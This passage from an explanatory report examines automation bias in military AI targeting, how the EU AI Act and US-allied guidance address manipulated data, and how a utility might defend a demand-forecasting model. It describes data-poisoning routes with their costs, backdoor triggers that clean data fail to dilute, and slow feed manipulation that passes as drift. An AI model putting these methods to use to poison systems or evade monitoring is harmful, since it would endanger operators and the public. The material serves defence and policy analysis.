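Military officials often answer such concerns by saying that people make the final decision. The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said this about the war with Iran. The claim fits Maven's design, but human control addresses the concerns only if people notice when the software is wrong.

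In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded to 59% of such events, while people without an aid responded to 97%. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were always correct. Having a second source on the screen did not prevent these errors, because many participants did not consult it or did not act on it.

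Students in a simulator have less training than officers and less at stake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that training helps, and that a short introduction may be worse than none. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, CNN's sources on the ship report said young analysts are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. This claim rests on testimony from a few officials, not on measurement.

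A good average record gives little reason to trust an AI system on a case that an opponent could have chosen. In peacetime, deferring to the system can be reasonable. If it is right 95% of the time and an analyst 90%, an analyst who always follows it makes half as many errors. But an adversary will try to cause the system's errors where they do the most damage.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that the problem grows over time. Commanders develop judgement by practising it, so an officer who has deferred to software for years may lack the experience to overrule it. The argument draws on Carl von Clausewitz's military theory, not on an experiment. Armies could test it with the war games Hershkovitz recommends, which give analysts and commanders plausible but unreliable AI output to see how they respond.

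Human review can catch false reports. Officials caught the false ship report by asking where the claim came from, although the aircraft had already taken off. Reviewers need time and access to the original sources, and someone has to make sure they check them.

### Does combining sources make deception harder?

The main argument for systems like Maven is that an opponent has to deceive many sensors at once. A wooden rocket launcher may fool a camera, but it has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from a steel one. Its builders can add heaters and metal, but each addition makes it more expensive. Combining sources also exposed the false warship tracks, because the webcams showed that the ships had not moved.

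The Minab strike also supports this argument. The information that could have prevented it existed in 2019, in a system that nobody had connected to the targeting database. If that information had been fed into Maven, the staff or the software could have detected a contradiction.

The cargo ship is the counterexample, because combining sources produced the false claim. The two cases differ because a source makes deception harder if it can contradict the others, but easier if it can trigger an action by itself. A chatbot that merges all the sources into one fluent answer hides disagreements a reviewer needs to see. Software could instead list the evidence for and against each claim, with its origin and date, and stop a strike if a recent image contradicts an old record.

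Having many sources can also give false confidence. Few of Maven's 179 feeds in 2024 would have covered any one building, and several databases may have copied the same old entry. Palantir's new tools look for inconsistencies, but copies of the same wrong entry are consistent with each other. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat raise a similar concern that everyone who uses the same model may have the same blind spots. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model functions, and that a senior Pentagon official promised in 2026 never again to depend on a single model. Using several suppliers would help to the extent that their models make different mistakes, but the altered news photographs showed that different models sometimes make the same ones.

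## What law and official guidance require of operators

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to protect their AI systems against manipulated data. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Maven. Security agencies in the US and allied countries have published advice that is more practical but voluntary.

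### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. It also sets several more specific duties concerning manipulated data.

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Be as resilient as possible to them, for example through backups or fail-safe plans |
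| Feedback loops | If the system keeps learning, reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs |
| Data poisoning | Where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pre-trained components |
| Manipulated inputs | Do the same for inputs designed to make the model err |

A bank might retrain its fraud detector on confirmed cases while its investigators check only the payments that the detector has flagged. Any fraud the detector misses is then labelled legitimate in the training data, and retraining makes the detector more likely to classify similar fraud as legitimate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses such loops under natural robustness, because they can shift a model's data without any attacker. The duty on feedback loops covers the bank, but the floodgate's controller does not learn, so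 its loop would fall under the general duty to be resilient instead.

Article 15 does not explicitly mention false data in a live feed. A model that reads a false temperature of 30 °C and correctly predicts electricity demand for a day at 30 °C has arguably made no mistake. A broader clause requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. This probably covers forged messages on an unprotected feed, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who warms another organisation's thermometer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the Article broadly, as requiring systems to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert their safeguards.

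These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), providers who breach them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that only uses the system (a "deployer" in the Act) has lighter duties. It must monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. That wording seems aimed more at unsuitable data than at forged data. A company that builds a system for its own use has both sets of duties.

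### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift. It can also qualify because its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The list does not include weather forecasting or share trading. Separate safety laws cover cars and, since July 2026, machinery, and the EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws.

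The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the rules for infrastructure narrowly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that a system is high-risk under this heading only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and its operator is a "critical entity", an organisation a government has formally designated as essential. The same software is not high-risk under this heading if an operator without that designation uses it.

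| Use by a critical entity | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | High-risk |
| Giving advice on traffic flow without changing the lights | Not high-risk |
| Looking for anomalies in grid data to monitor load and stability | High-risk |
| Watching a grid's computer networks for cyberattacks | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with separate core safety functions | Not high-risk |

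A system that detects false meter readings could fit either of the grid monitoring descriptions, because it looks for anomalies in load data to catch attackers. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, since the European Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose. The Commission also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

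### Later dates and missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products, it postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. As Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes, the exemption also covers new units of an existing model, so a supplier could keep selling an old design after 2027.

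The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. The drafting has also drawn complaints about secrecy. In late November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

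In January 2026 the telecommunications standards body ETSI released a related standard, EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to retirement. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it addresses data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The standard applies to systems built on deep neural networks, so it would not cover the SpamBayes filter or the Abilene traffic detector. It would give providers the legal presumption only if the EU listed it for that purpose.

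Providers may also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

### How much robustness is "appropriate"?

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the Act for leaving robustness insufficiently specified, and doubts that the coming standards will be detailed enough to help. For example, a compliance questionnaire in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks providers what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, and they have to supply the number themselves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several test methods, including stress tests, checks for shifting data and deliberately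 injected faults, but providers cannot tell from the results alone whether a system is robust enough.

Supporters of the open wording can reply that fixed thresholds would soon become outdated, because new attacks may defeat a system that passed last year's test. A single threshold would also make little sense in a law that covers both hiring software and power grids. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* instead offers criteria for adjusting safeguards in proportion to risk.

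The reply is right about numerical thresholds. The padded grid detectors, for example, would have met a threshold of 90%, although nobody had tested them against an attacker who knew about the padding. But a standard could still require providers to test against an attacker who knows the defences, and to publish error rates with and without manipulation, without setting a threshold. Article 15 currently requires them to declare only accuracy, so the buyer of a forecasting model like those tested on Swiss electricity demand would learn its usual error, but not that false temperatures can multiply it.

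### Securing the data

*AI Data Security* (2025) advises operators to record where data came from, digitally sign the original and every revision, and keep the history in a database that allows additions but no undetected changes. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies also describe two ways to poison training data from the web. The first targets image collections that consist only of web addresses. When a listed website closes, anyone can buy its domain name and put different pictures at the old addresses. An attacker can often buy enough domain names to poison a collection for about $1,000, and in one case $60 was enough. The second targets the copies of Wikipedia released for download twice a month. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is made can get false text into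 it before other editors notice, and might reach as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Publishing one for each picture defeats the first method because a replacement picture produces a different code. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. Hashes do not help with ordinary web pages, which are supposed to change. For these, the agencies suggest trusting only content that appears on many different sites, which would stop a lone forger but not a network of sites like Pravda.

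Some of the advice on monitoring is risky. The NSA and its partners write that slow changes in a model's behaviour probably come from natural changes in the input (data drift), while abrupt changes are more likely to come from attacks. This may be true of most incidents, but an attacker who knows the rule can poison the data gradually, as in the boiling frog attack on Abilene. The agencies also suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones. The 250-document study, published five months later, found that this hardly helps when the clean data do not contain the trigger.

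### What a digital signature proves

To sign a reading, a weather station first computes the hash h of its message. It then combines h with a private key d that only the station knows. In RSA, a widely used method, the signature is

s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The station publishes n and a second number e, and anyone can then check whether

sᵉ mod n = h.

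If n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a hash of 4 has the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the receiver confirms that 16³ mod 33 = 4. If someone alters the temperature in transit and the hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the receiver rejects the message. Anyone could work out d from numbers this small, but real values of n have more than 600 digits. The agencies recommend newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

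A valid signature proves that the message came from someone with the private key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. A hash alone proves less, because an attacker who replaces both the data and the hash leaves no mismatch. But a signature does not prove that the reading is true. If an attacker heats a thermometer, the misleading reading can still carry a valid signature. The agencies acknowledge the same limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits.

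An attacker can also resend an old signed message. To guard against this, the station has to include the time or a serial number in what it signs, and the receiver has to check it. Gaps in the serial numbers also reveal missing messages. If an intruder steals the key or takes over the station, false readings will carry valid signatures.

### Safe fallback and human responsibility

In December 2025, CISA and other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises power stations, waterworks and other sites where computers control physical equipment. It recommends that operators log an AI system's inputs and outputs, define limits for safe behaviour, and switch to conventional automation or manual control if the system exceeds them. It also recommends that staff practise working without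 the AI and learn to check its output against other sensors. The agencies add that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the network. An attacker who takes over the AI system could then still use it to give bad advice, but would have no open connection to the equipment.

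CISA and its partner agencies say humans are ultimately responsible for safety. They advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before the operator notices. They also note that most technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial control. Their document imposes no legal obligations on operators.

### Example: a utility that forecasts demand

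Suppose an electricity company buys an AI model that forecasts the next day's demand from past demand and an online temperature feed. Under the draft guidelines, the model is not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. The Digital Omnibus limits this exemption, because any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. If a bad forecast could cause dangerous power cuts, the company should not assume that the model is exempt. Even if the model is exempt, the company can write the requirements of Article 15 into its purchase contract.

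| Measure | Source | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed temperatures | May 2025 guidance | Readings altered on the way | False readings from the weather service itself |
| Hashes and a signed history of stored data | May 2025 guidance | Past demand figures edited before retraining | Data that were false on arrival |
| Tests with manipulated inputs | Article 15, both sets of guidance | A model that overreacts to small temperature errors | Attacks the testers did not try |
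| Comparison with other thermometers | December 2025 guidance | Large errors in one feed | Errors within the usual disagreement |
| Comparison of forecasts with actual demand | Both sets of guidance | Large errors, after the event | Errors small enough to look normal |

Article 15 and the December guidance also call for a fallback. Whenever the previous day's forecast was wrong by more than 4%, the company could use demand from the same day of the previous week as its forecast. If demand is 8,000 megawatts and false temperatures cause an error of 11%, the company is 880 megawatts short on the first day and switches to the fallback on the second. An attacker who keeps the error at 3% never triggers the switch and leaves the company 240 megawatts short every day. A more sophisticated fallback model would be no safer if it used the same false temperatures.

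Slow manipulation is harder to catch. Suppose an intruder at the weather service lowers the reported temperature by another 0.05 °C each day, and the company retrains its model every week on recent data. After 60 days the reports are 3 °C too low, but the forecasts are still accurate because the model has adapted. The signatures are valid, and the May guidance suggests that such a trend, if anyone notices it, is probably drift, which is usually fixed by retraining. When the intruder stops, the model treats a true 2 °C as if it were 5 °C and forecasts too little demand for heating. If the company had compared the reports with its own thermometer, it would have seen the gap growing weeks earlier.
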